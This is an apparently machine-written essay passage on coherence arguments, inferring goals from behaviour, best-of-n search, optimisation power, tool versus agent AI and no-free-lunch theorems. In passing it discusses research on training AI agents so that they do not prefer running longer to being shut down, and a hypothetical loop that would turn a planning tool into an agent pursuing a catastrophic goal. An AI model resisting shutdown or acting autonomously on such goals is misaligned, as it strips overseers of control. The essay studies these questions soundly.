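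This seems right, and Shah's construction doesn't answer it. But the pressure Grace describes starts from things the agent or its makers already want. She expects an agent that reforms itself to end up much as it was, but with more consistent preferences. If it has been treating a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also acknowledges that an agent with no preferences would face no such pressure.

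Training can have a similar effect. If a training process scores an AI system on outcomes, strategies that run in circles will score badly, and the trained system is unlikely to favour them. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* describes programmers who notice their AI spending money on circular taxi rides and correct it, without needing a theory of why this is irrational. This is a good argument that capable AI systems will be more coherent than Shah's construction requires, but it depends on a training score or on the programmers' preference not to spend money on such rides.

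It is unclear how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that humans still fail the Allais test after a very long period of evolution. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) goes further with his hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. He argues that pursuing only one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. This hypothesis could be true of agents left to themselves but false of agents trained hard on a single score. If it is right, making an agent more intelligent won't reliably make even its existing goals more coherent.

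### Must a rational agent rank everything?

Thornley's attack is on an earlier step. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" according to which any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. He went through the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them has this content:

| Theorem or argument | Content | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
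| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected-utility representation | Dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Constraints on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Preferences and dominated strategies |
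| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies are those that maximise expected utility under some suitable probabilities | Agents without complete and transitive preferences, since it assumes both |

Money-pump arguments do connect the axioms with losses, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives one for each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Thornley objects that these arguments are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how agents behave. Three of Gustafsson's arguments also assume the fourth axiom, completeness, so much depends on whether his argument for that axiom works.

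An agent violates completeness when it leaves two options unranked. Suppose a woman has a Fabergé egg and a dollar, and can't rank the egg against her long-lost wedding album, with or without the dollar. Since she doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, she may swap them for it. Since she doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, she may then swap the album for the egg, which leaves her a dollar poorer with nothing in return.

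She may do this, but her preferences don't require it. Thornley proposes that such an agent adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg to the album.

The policy never requires the agent to take something she likes less than another available option, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and that she knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose she has turned down A, and the policy makes her take C although she prefers B. The policy must have ruled out B because B is worse than A. But C is worse than B, so it is also worse than A, and everything now on offer is worse than what she gave up. She would have seen this coming and kept A.

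Critics have attacked this last assumption because real agents rarely know what they will be offered next. Thornley replies that such losses are then due to the agent's ignorance and don't show that anything is wrong with its preferences. This answers the philosophical question better than the practical one, because someone who keeps losing dollars may find it easier to rank eggs and albums than to foresee every trade. But comparing every option with every other may take more effort than saving the occasional dollar is worth.

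Thornley has since proposed deliberately using such gaps. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he suggests training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they would not prefer running longer to being shut down early.

If Thornley is right, rationality requires even less than the theorem's axioms suggest. An agent that wants both ones and changes could leave all 23 strings in the Pareto set unranked without being exploitable. If he is wrong, the agent has to rank them, but it may use any trade-off between ones and changes.

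### Reading the goal off the behaviour

If the theory doesn't specify what an agent should want, we may still be able to infer what it does want by watching it. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward for each state of the world and looks for behaviour that earns as much as possible.

Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards fit in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an agent takes action 1 in every state. Its behaviour is optimal for a list of rewards R exactly when, for every other action a,

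(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities that action 1 and action a lead from one state to another, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it always takes action 1, so the condition is that taking action a once and then returning to action 1 never leads to a higher expected total. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for any behaviour, because the total is then zero whichever action the agent takes.

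Ng and Russell therefore also looked for rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the next-best action by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This excludes the zero reward in ordinary cases, but the researchers chose these criteria themselves, and the behaviour would fit many other rewards equally well. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator has the same problem on a smaller scale. If he accepts every option below $500,000 a life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has no options in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000.

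The argument so far has assumed a perfectly competent agent, but people make mistakes. A weak chess player who is trying to win and a strong one who is trying to lose can make the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) address this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, well or badly. If someone turns left at every fork in the road, she may want to go left and be good at getting what she wants. She may want to go right and always do the opposite of what would help. Or she may want nothing and turn left out of habit. All three explanations always predict the same turns, so watching her for longer won't show which one is correct.

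Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't identify its goal, if simplicity means having a short program. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. But given a program for the behaviour, a few extra lines turn it into a perfect planner with a reward for doing exactly what the agent does. A few different lines give a planner that perfectly minimises the opposite reward, or one that ignores its reward. All three are at most a fixed length longer than the shortest possible explanation. The true account of a person's values and mistakes will probably be longer, because it contains information that her behaviour alone does not.

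People can usually infer each other's aims because they already assume a good deal about what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone inferring preferences needs such assumptions, which they call normative, and that observation can't supply them. The person at the fork may still have a goal. If she wants to go left, closing the left-hand road will frustrate her, whether or not an observer could have inferred her goal.

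### What a goal has to contain when results are uncertain

Decision theory adds to the notion of an optimum when results are uncertain. Ranking the results is enough to identify the best choice if each choice has a known result, but usually not if the results are uncertain. Suppose one program returns a string with five ones every time, while another returns 11111111 half the time and 00000000 the other half. Someone who wants as many ones as possible can rank all the strings and still not know which program to run.

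The axioms require her to give the strings numbers that also reflect how much better one is than another. The reliable program scores higher, 5 to 4, if she values each string by its number of ones, but the risky program scores higher, 32 to 25, if she values it by the square of that number. Both scales put the strings in the same order and satisfy all four axioms, so a person using the theory must supply both her ranking of the strings and her view of how much risk is worth taking for more ones.

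## What does more search add once there is a goal?

Once there is a goal, more search usually gives better results, and in simple cases one can calculate the improvement. The simplest way to use more search is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n candidates at random, scoring them all and returning the one with the highest score.

### The best of n draws

Suppose the draws are independent and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n scores is below a given level t only if all n scores are, and the chance of that is tⁿ. The average highest score is therefore

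∫₀¹ (1 − tⁿ) dt = n/(n + 1).

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best score averages 1/2 with one draw, 2/3 with two, and about 0.99 with 100. This extends to other distributions if we replace each score with its percentile, the share of candidates that score lower, because percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when ties are negligible. The best of 100 draws therefore comes, on average, from the 99th percentile, whatever the objective.

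Keeping the best also changes how likely each candidate is to come out. A candidate at percentile u becomes nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was with a single draw. For n = 100, the very top candidates become about 100 times as likely, and the middling ones almost never appear. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averages the logarithm of this factor over the candidates that the new procedure returns. Among those candidates the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is

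log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, the shift is 3.6 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), or 5.2 bits, since one nat is about 1.44 bits. Ties can only make the shift smaller, and it is zero when the objective is constant and ties are broken at random.

Without ties, the objective affects the direction of the shift but not its size, which depends only on the number of draws. A program that returns the worst of 100 draws also shifts the distribution by 5.2 bits, but towards the other end.

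Among the 256 eight-bit strings, eight have exactly seven ones and one has eight, so a random string has at least seven ones with probability 9/256, about 3.5%. The best of 100 random draws has at least seven ones with probability 1 − (247/256)¹⁰⁰, about 97%.

| Draws | Average ones in the best string | Chance of at least seven ones | Upper limit on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.5% | 0 bits |
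| 10 | 6.1 | 30% | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 7.3 | 97% | 5.2 bits |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | over 99.9% | 8.5 bits |

Now suppose the program draws 100 strings, scores them all, and returns one at random. The chance that this string has at least seven ones is again 3.5%. The program very probably drew a good string, but its output is no better than a single draw. If it instead returns the string with the most zeros, the output will have at least seven ones only if all 100 strings do, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁵. The extra draws help only if the selection rule uses the scores to favour strings with more ones.

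### Why returns diminish, and when they don't

Going from n draws to n + 1 raises the average highest score by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). The second draw adds 1/6, while the 101st adds about 1/10,300. A new draw helps only if it beats all the earlier ones, which becomes less likely as their number grows. The highest score so far also tends to be closer to the maximum, which leaves less room for improvement.

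More search usually brings diminishing returns, even if scores have no ceiling. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 is 3.9, and the best of a million is 4.9. More generally, if the chance of an extreme score falls at least exponentially as the score rises, the average best score grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of draws.

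More search adds more when scores have heavier tails. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x², for x of at least 1. The average best score from n draws then grows roughly as the square root of n, so a hundred times as many draws gives a best score about ten times as high. A publisher reading manuscripts may be in a similar position if a few books sell far more than all the others, but reading more manuscripts only helps if the publisher can tell which ones those are.

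All these figures assume independent draws from an unchanging source and an evaluator that measures the right thing without error. With a faulty score, harder selection can make the result worse. The figures also assume that the program learns nothing from one draw to the next. If it can avoid repeating failed attempts, returns may not diminish. For example, when someone tries the 256 possible strings for a forgotten eight-bit password without repeating any, each attempt adds the same 1/256 to the chance of having found it.

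A search that uses its scores to choose what to try next can do far better than blind drawing. Random draws of 100-bit strings would take about 10³⁰ attempts, on average, to produce the string of all ones. A program that flips each bit in turn, and keeps the flips that add a one, needs 100 flips. But the password lock would give this program no guidance, since every wrong string gets the same score. The method works only when the objective gives partial credit, so the choice of what to try next also depends on the objective.

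### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power applies to a single result rather than a whole procedure. It is log₂(1/P), where P is the chance that a random candidate would do at least as well. P depends on both the ordering and a base measure, which gives each candidate a weight. So far, each of the 256 strings has had equal weight.

An eight-bit string with exactly seven ones scores log₂(256/9), or 4.83 bits, if the objective is the most ones. If the objective is the most zeros, every string except 11111111 is at least as good, so the same string scores log₂(256/255), or about 0.006 bits. The base measure can matter nearly as much as the ordering. If the strings come from a biased coin that lands on one 90% of the time, a random string has at least seven ones with probability 81%, and the string with seven ones scores only 0.3 bits when the objective is the most ones.

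Each extra bit doubles the average number of random draws needed to do as well. Matching a 4.83-bit result takes about 28 draws on average, and matching an 8-bit result takes 256, so bits are a reasonable unit for measuring what a search has achieved.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky connects the measure with physical entropy. Suppose a switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows its position. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of disorder from it, but by the second law of thermodynamics at least as much must go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat, so the physical system as a whole is no more orderly. The change is progress only under a preference ordering that ranks outcomes by the position of the switch and not by the state of the photon. Yudkowsky adds that someone whose preferences were maximally disordered could not optimise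 anything.

### What the bits leave out

A low score for optimisation power is weak evidence that anything was optimising, because a single random draw scores 1.44 bits on average if there are no ties. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that even a fairly high score can be misleading. A 10-bit result has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without optimisation, but if every optimiser that might have been at work would have reached 100 bits, the result is evidence against there having been one. We need to know how likely the result is both with an optimiser and without one, and optimisation power gives only a version of the second probability.

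The measure also depends on the size of the comparison set. A program that returns the smallest number in a list scores 8 bits if the list runs from 0 to 255 and 16 bits if it runs from 0 to 65,535. If the list is in order, the program simply returns the first item in both cases. For this reason, a commenter on the essay suggested that "factor" would be a better word than "power".

Another commenter compared a climber on a landscape with a single hill to one who finds the highest of many peaks. Both may reach an equally rare height, but the second climber's feat seems more impressive. Yudkowsky replied that this difference concerns effort, which depends on the searcher. Water runs downhill without effort, and chess might look just as easy to a sufficiently advanced mind. The height reached and the effort spent are separate quantities, like a journey's distance and the fuel it took, and both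 are useful.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the optimiser. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A base measure that weights all possible states of the world equally would not reflect this difference. A better one would make tacos less likely in the desert, but the commenter argues that finding it is practically the whole problem, because it requires knowing which things are hard to bring about. Another participant objects that if you know exactly how a system works, nothing it does will surprise you, so it will no longer count as an optimiser. Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, replies that the probability is conditional on there being no optimiser, and need not match what anyone believes.

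This difficulty is mild for strings, because we can choose coin flips as the baseline for the search, but there may be no good baseline for a person or a company.

### Repairing the measure

An ordering does not record how much better one result is than another. Coming second out of three seems more of an achievement if second place is almost as good as first than if it is barely better than last. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore considers weighting each outcome by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst outcome. The measure then uses the share of this excess utility that lies on outcomes at least as good as the result, rather than the share of the probability.

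The proposal fails because the worst outcome affects every score, even if it can't happen. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. The best one accounts for two thirds of the excess utility, so achieving it scores 0.58 bits. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000, achieving the best outcome scores 1.58 bits, although the possible outcomes haven't changed.

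Another approach uses a result by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Any utility function over finitely many outcomes corresponds to a probability distribution in which better outcomes are exponentially more likely. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome, in a code designed for that distribution. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so doubling every utility doubles the reduction in bits. Since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, the number of bits is arbitrary too.

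Altair and the Dovetail group weaken the definition instead. *Order-theoretic optimization* uses two orderings, one of the system's states and one of moments in time, and a system optimises if its state moves up the first ordering as time passes. A string that changes from 00000001 to 00000011 and then to 00000111 is optimising if states are ranked by their number of ones, and doing the reverse if they are ranked by their number of zeros. This definition doesn't require knowing how probable any string was. An agent needs utilities to choose between gambles, but Altair argues that gradient descent and natural selection don't need them, because they never compare gambles.

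The drawback is that an ordering gives the direction of a change but not its size. Going from five ones to six and going from six to seven are both improvements, but we can't tell from the ordering alone which is larger. If we weight all strings equally, the first step adds 1.3 bits and the second adds 2.0, because strings with many ones are rarer. Dovetail accepts that such comparisons require something more, such as a probability measure or a utility function. Altair compares optimisation to an object and Yudkowsky's number to the object's length, since optimisation is the movement up the ordering and the number measures how much movement there was.

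This seems the most sensible way to divide the problem, although it doesn't settle the choice of base measure. The proposals differ in nearly every other respect, but they all take an ordering or a utility function as an input rather than deriving one from the amount of search.

### The planner that only gives advice

A route planner may look like a counterexample, since it can find excellent routes without seeming to want anything. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued along these lines in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents. Both work out which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user, who can follow the advice, change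 the settings or ignore it. His main example of a tool is Google Maps. He holds that it has no utility function driving it, and that describing such a program as wanting something is a mistake.

Karnofsky had sketched a much more capable program of this kind a year earlier, in an email to the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. The sketch, which appears in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), is a few lines of pseudocode, and runs like this:

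1. Construct a utility function from the user's request.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome and calculate its utility.
3. If the utility is higher than the highest so far, remember the action.
4. When no actions are left, report the remembered one.

This is the ordinary search loop, and its first line constructs a utility function. That does not refute Karnofsky's claim, which was about the program as a whole. The code does not score whether the user takes the route, so the program has no incentive to trick anyone into taking it. The program has no goal of its own, but it can return one action out of millions only because each user request supplies a way of comparing them.

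Tallinn thought that the distinction between tools and agents would be hard to maintain. A system that answers questions may have implicit goals, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true, and almost every AI system has components that maximise something. He also suggested that someone could easily turn the planner into an agent by adding a main loop that repeatedly queries it for the best action and carries that action out. His example was a loop that queries the planner for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work, though he was more worried about what a malicious user would ask for. In either case, whoever writes the loop or types the request supplies the purpose, rather than the planner.

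Yudkowsky objected to the word "each" in the second step, pointing out in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that Google Maps does not check every possible route. If he were designing it, he would begin with A*, a standard method that extends the partial routes with the smallest total of length so far and estimated distance remaining. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance, A* finds a shortest route. A faster version gives the estimate extra weight, which sends the search more directly towards the destination but guarantees only that the route is within a known factor of the shortest. With a weight of 1.5, it could return a 140-kilometre route when a 100-kilometre one exists. Two programs with the same map and goal may therefore give different answers.

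The gap is larger for harder problems. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube, so the evaluator is perfect. Yet according to Yudkowsky, it took about fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and about another fifteen to develop a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A planner facing general problems in the real world will fall far short of the true optimum, and its answer will depend partly on the utility function and partly on "what sort of answer the AI finds easy to invent".

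The search method can affect the answer in ways the objective doesn't specify. Suppose each eight-bit string is scored by its number of ones, except that 00000000 scores 9. A hill-climber that starts at 00110010 and flips one bit at a time will stop at 11111111, which scores 8, because every neighbouring string scores 7. The restriction to one-bit flips has determined the output as much as the objective has. But 11111111 is still the second-best string, and a program that examines all 256 will return 00000000. More search reduces the method's influence without reducing the objective's, at least if the search eventually reaches every candidate. After a complete search, the method matters only if candidates tie for the best score.

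Yudkowsky also doubts that the final step, reporting the answer, can be done without an objective. If someone asks Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. To give a useful explanation, the program has to select one from many by some standard, such as how accurate the user's beliefs will be afterwards or how satisfied the user will feel. These standards favour different explanations. Karnofsky's planner therefore needs one objective for choosing the action and another for describing it, but his sketch specifies only the first.

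### Searches with an exchangeable target

If the goal is an input, the same search should be reusable for different goals. In *What’s General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a broad class and returns a plan that scores well on it. His example is a colleague who, over a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. The colleague had done most of these things only once and still did them decently.

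Wentworth thinks that many people underestimate such processes because they imagine a search as generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the shops instead notices that her time is scarce and shops are plentiful, so she looks for a gap in her calendar and then picks a shop near where she will be. If she is buying frozen food, she looks for a gap just before she goes home. Each step rules out a huge number of plans without her considering them individually.

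Shortcuts like these often carry over to other goals. One way to produce them is to ignore some of the constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit helps us choose which corridor to try first. The same method works for most other exits in that maze. Similarly, if someone has little free time, it helps to check her calendar first whether she is planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. Wentworth concludes that shortcuts tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal.

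A search of this kind also sets targets that nobody gave it. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it may first look for a route to Sacramento. This target depends on the original goal, since Sacramento is worth reaching only because it may lie on the way to Seattle. If the user changes the destination to Las Vegas, a route to Sacramento is no longer useful.

The idea has limits, some of which Wentworth states. No efficient search could handle every problem that can be described briefly, and solving a problem takes more than planning, since it also requires gathering information and carrying out the plan. Straight-line distance doesn't help with moderating an online debate, and it can even do harm in the maze if the goal is to find the longest path instead of the shortest. A program built around that shortcut could be given the new goal but would search in the wrong places, so being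 able to change the target does not guarantee equally good results for every target.

It is also uncertain whether trained AI systems will contain a search like this. Wentworth expects them to, because training tends to favour compact solutions, and one search that works for many problems takes up less room than a separate solution for each. His argument requires a network that can represent such a search and training problems that are varied enough. A system trained on a narrow range of tasks might do well with memorised responses, or might steer like the heat-seeking missile, without comparing plans. Its goal, if it has one, would then be spread through its behaviour, with no separate input that anyone could replace.

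## What can be said about search when the goal is unknown?

Someone who writes a search program often doesn't know which goals people will use it for. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, under certain assumptions, no search program does better than its rivals on average across all possible goals. Their result, the no-free-lunch theorem, doesn't prove that search is useless, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

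In the theorem, an objective exists, but the program has no access to it in advance. Each time the program examines a candidate, an evaluator returns the candidate's score on that objective.

### Three candidates and eight objectives

The theorem concerns a finite set of candidates with a finite set of possible scores, and makes three further assumptions:

- The program never scores the same candidate twice.
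- We judge the program only by the scores it has seen, for example by the highest of them.
- Every possible assignment of scores to candidates is equally likely to be the objective.

Under these assumptions, every method has the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (Alabert, Caballero and colleagues, 2014) expresses this by counting objectives. Every method that makes no random choices gets y₁, …, yₘ as its first m scores on the same number of objectives. With n candidates and k possible scores, that number is kⁿ⁻ᵐ.

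Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible objectives. One method examines A, B and C in that order. Another starts with C, then examines A if C scored 1 and B if C scored 0.

| Scores of A, B, C | Sequence seen by the first method | Sequence seen by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
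| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both methods produce each of the eight possible sequences exactly once. The same is true of any other method, because we can always work out the objective from the sequence. A method without random choices always starts with the same candidate, so the first number is that candidate's score. This score determines which candidate comes second, so we know whose score the second number is, and so on. So two different objectives can't produce the same sequence, and since there are eight objectives and eight sequences, every sequence occurs once.

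If the search stops after m evaluations, the other n − m candidates can have any scores, so each sequence of m scores is consistent with kⁿ⁻ᵐ objectives. The theorem also covers randomised methods, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

Every method therefore finds a 1 within one evaluation for four of the eight objectives, within two for six, and within three for seven. The eighth objective has no 1 to find. More search helps every method, as it did with random draws, and the choice of method makes no difference.

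*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, also gives the average number of evaluations a search needs to find a good enough candidate. If g of the n candidates are good enough, and all objectives with g good candidates are equally likely, the average is (n + 1)/(g + 1). For the 256 eight-bit strings, that is 128.5 evaluations if one string is good enough and 25.7 if nine are.

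### Where to look and what to keep

When every objective is equally likely, the theorem implies that it doesn't matter which candidates a program examines, but this doesn't extend to which one the program returns. Suppose a program examines two of the three candidates and returns one of them. If it returns the one with the higher score, its output scores 1 under six of the eight objectives. If it ignores the scores and returns either at random, its output scores 1 under four on average, and if it returns the one with the lower score, the number is two. So a selection rule that follows the scores still beats one that doesn't.

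Search can also work well under the theorem's assumptions. Suppose scores run from 1 to 10 and all objectives are equally likely. Each new candidate then has a one in ten chance of scoring 10, so any method has a 90% chance of finding a 10 within 22 evaluations, whether there are 256 candidates or a billion. No method is better than picking at random, which does well here but badly when good candidates are rare, as in a search for a forgotten password.

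### Matching a method to its problems

Few people believe that all objectives are equally likely in practice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, doesn't recommend believing it either, and treats the assumption as a device for comparing methods. His account starts from a formula that holds for any probabilities. The chance that a method achieves a given level of performance is

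Σ P(f) × D(f),

where the sum runs over all objectives f. P(f) is the probability that f is the objective, and D(f) is the chance that the method reaches that level of performance if it is. The D values depend only on the method, and the P values only on the problems it will meet. Mathematicians call a sum of this kind an inner product, and it is large when both lists have their large values in the same places.

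In the three-candidate case, suppose the performance of interest is finding a 1 on the first attempt. For a method that starts with A, D is 1 for the four objectives that give A a 1, and 0 for the other four. For a method that starts with B, D is 1 for the four that give B a 1, and 0 for the rest. If all eight objectives are equally likely, both methods succeed half the time. But if the objective that gives a 1 to A alone has a probability of one half, and the other seven split the remaining half equally, starting with A succeeds 71% of the time and starting with B 29%.

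One of Wolpert's examples compares two programs that are both supposed to find low scores. One moves downhill and the other moves uphill, yet their average scores over all objectives are equal. When all objectives are equally likely, the scores a program has already found carry no information about the scores it hasn't, so knowing which way the slope has run so far doesn't help it choose where to look next. The result is hard to believe because moving downhill usually does lead to lower scores in practice.

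Someone who prefers the downhill program needs a reason to think the likely objectives are ones on which it does well. Showing that real problems are not spread evenly over all objectives isn't enough, because the uneven spread could favour the uphill program, for example if the lowest point usually sat in a narrow hole at the top of a hill. Wolpert suggests that decades of work on finding short routes through many cities have produced good algorithms because those algorithms fit the particular routing problems researchers care about.

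Wolpert makes the same point about cross-validation, in which researchers hold back some of their data, test several learning methods on it and choose the one that does best. Averaged over all possible objectives, choosing the method that does worst would work just as well. Wolpert doesn't suggest that anyone should do this. He thinks scientists are relying on an assumption about the world that is very hard to write down and that almost nobody disputes. He also speculates that a different kind of comparison might justify the usual practice, since two methods can have equal averages even if one sometimes wins by a wide margin and the other only ever wins narrowly.

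### When the scores can't be shuffled

The theorem also holds for some smaller classes of objectives. A class is closed under permutation if any shuffling of the scores among the candidates gives an objective that is also in the class. Igel and Toussaint report the sharper theorem that, when the objectives in a class are equally likely, all methods do equally well on average if and only if the class is closed under permutation.

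With the forgotten password, for example, there are 256 possible objectives. Each gives a 1 to one string and a 0 to the rest, and shuffling the scores of one always gives another. Every method that never repeats a guess therefore needs 128.5 attempts on average.

Now suppose the lock also displays how many of the eight bits are right. There are still 256 equally likely objectives, one for each password, but the class is no longer closed under shuffling. A shuffle could give a score of 0 to a string one bit away from the string that scores 8, which no password would produce. A program that flips each bit in turn and keeps the flips that raise the score now finds the password within nine evaluations. A program that keeps the flips that lower the score ends up with every bit wrong. The programmer did not know the password, but knowing how the scores would be arranged around it was enough to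 make the first method far better than the second.

Few classes are closed under permutation. With three candidates and two possible scores, 15 of the 255 non-empty classes are closed, and with four candidates, 31 of 65,535 are. This count is not very persuasive by itself, since nobody picks practical problems by drawing a class at random. Igel and Toussaint's better argument is that in most practical problems some candidates are neighbours, and their scores are related. Swapping two stops on a delivery route, for instance, usually changes its length only a little. A class that excludes objectives with the steepest possible jumps between neighbours, or with the largest possible number of separate valleys, isn't closed.

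The result also extends to objectives that are not equally likely. All methods then do equally well only if any two objectives that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. If someone knows that the short routes are more likely to be in one part of the map, this condition does not hold.

The theorem barely applies when candidates are points on a continuous line. Alabert and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, all search methods perform equally well there only if the objective is essentially constant, which leaves nothing to find. For any other objective, equal performance would require scores at nearby points to be no more alike than scores at distant ones. That is possible with a handful of separate candidates, but not with a reasonably well-behaved function on a line.

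*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) compared all 24 orders of examining four candidates. Over all 16 objectives that score each candidate 0 or 1, the results agreed with the no free lunch theorem. When Sroka built new test sets by adding and subtracting those objectives, some orders did consistently better than others.

Breaking the conditions allows one method to be better than another but doesn't identify which. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch. The computer scientists Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener proved that for any objective a search method handles efficiently, there are many related objectives on which it does badly. So a method that suits ordinary problems may still fail on a slightly altered one.

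### The argument for intelligent design

Sroka notes that the mathematician William Dembski used the theorems to argue for intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause shaped living things. In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, he argued that an evolutionary search does no better than blind search when averaged over all the landscapes it might face. If evolution nevertheless produced complex organisms, its landscape must have been helpful, and he thought this called for a designer.

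The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the averaging assumption is far from true in biology. If every assignment of fitness to genomes were equally likely, changing a single letter of an organism's DNA would be as disastrous as rewriting all of it at random. But organisms with nearly identical DNA tend to have similar chances of survival. In his review of the book, Wolpert complained that the argument was too vague to assess and that the theorem assumes a fixed objective, whereas species evolve in response to one another. The geneticist H. Allen Orr objected that evolution isn't searching for a target chosen in advance.

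Dembski was right that selection needs a helpful landscape, and the theorem supports him. But it doesn't follow that someone designed the landscape. Small changes to a cell's chemistry often have small effects because of how molecules behave, and the theorem has no bearing on why molecules behave that way.

### Free lunches in self-play

Wolpert and Macready later found an exception to their own result in self-play, where a program searches for a good player of some game by making candidates play against opponents, then returns one candidate as its champion. Wolpert mentions such free lunches only briefly, but a small case shows how they arise.

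Suppose there are two players, A and B, and two opponents. Each of the four possible matches ends in a win or a loss for the player, so there are 16 possible tables of results, all equally likely. A program may see the results of two matches before it chooses one player as champion. The choice succeeds only if the champion would beat both opponents.

One program makes A and B each play the first opponent, and returns a player that won, if there is one. That player has an even chance of beating the second opponent, so the program succeeds in 6 of the 16 cases. A second program makes A play both opponents, returns A if it wins twice, and otherwise returns B. It succeeds whenever at least one player can beat both opponents, which is in 7 cases. Neither program repeats a match or uses prior information about the players, but the second does better on average.

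The theorem doesn't apply because the champion's quality depends partly on unobserved matches, so we're no longer judging a program only by the scores it has obtained. Self-play still needs an objective, even though no one has to write down what a good player is like. The rules of the game settle who wins each match, but something also has to determine how wins and losses add up to a good player. If success meant beating the first opponent alone, the first program would succeed in 12 cases and the second in 10.

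### Trading structure for search

No-free-lunch theorems describe averages over many problems. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law*, instead asks how much search a single problem requires and how much of that search prior knowledge can save. The problem is to find a short computer program that generates a given sequence of symbols. In many searches for such a program, the only information available about a candidate is its score, which is how much of the sequence it reproduces.

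The difficulty depends on what Silva calls the coupling width, the largest number of parts of a program that must all change together before the score moves. Consider a combination lock with four dials of ten digits each, all set wrongly. If the lock gives no sign until all four dials are right, the coupling width is 4 and there are 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations to try. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the coupling width is 1 and 36 attempts are enough. In general, if each part has d possible settings, the coupling width is κ, and m of the combined changes improve the score, then in the worst case the number of candidates a search must score is at least proportional to

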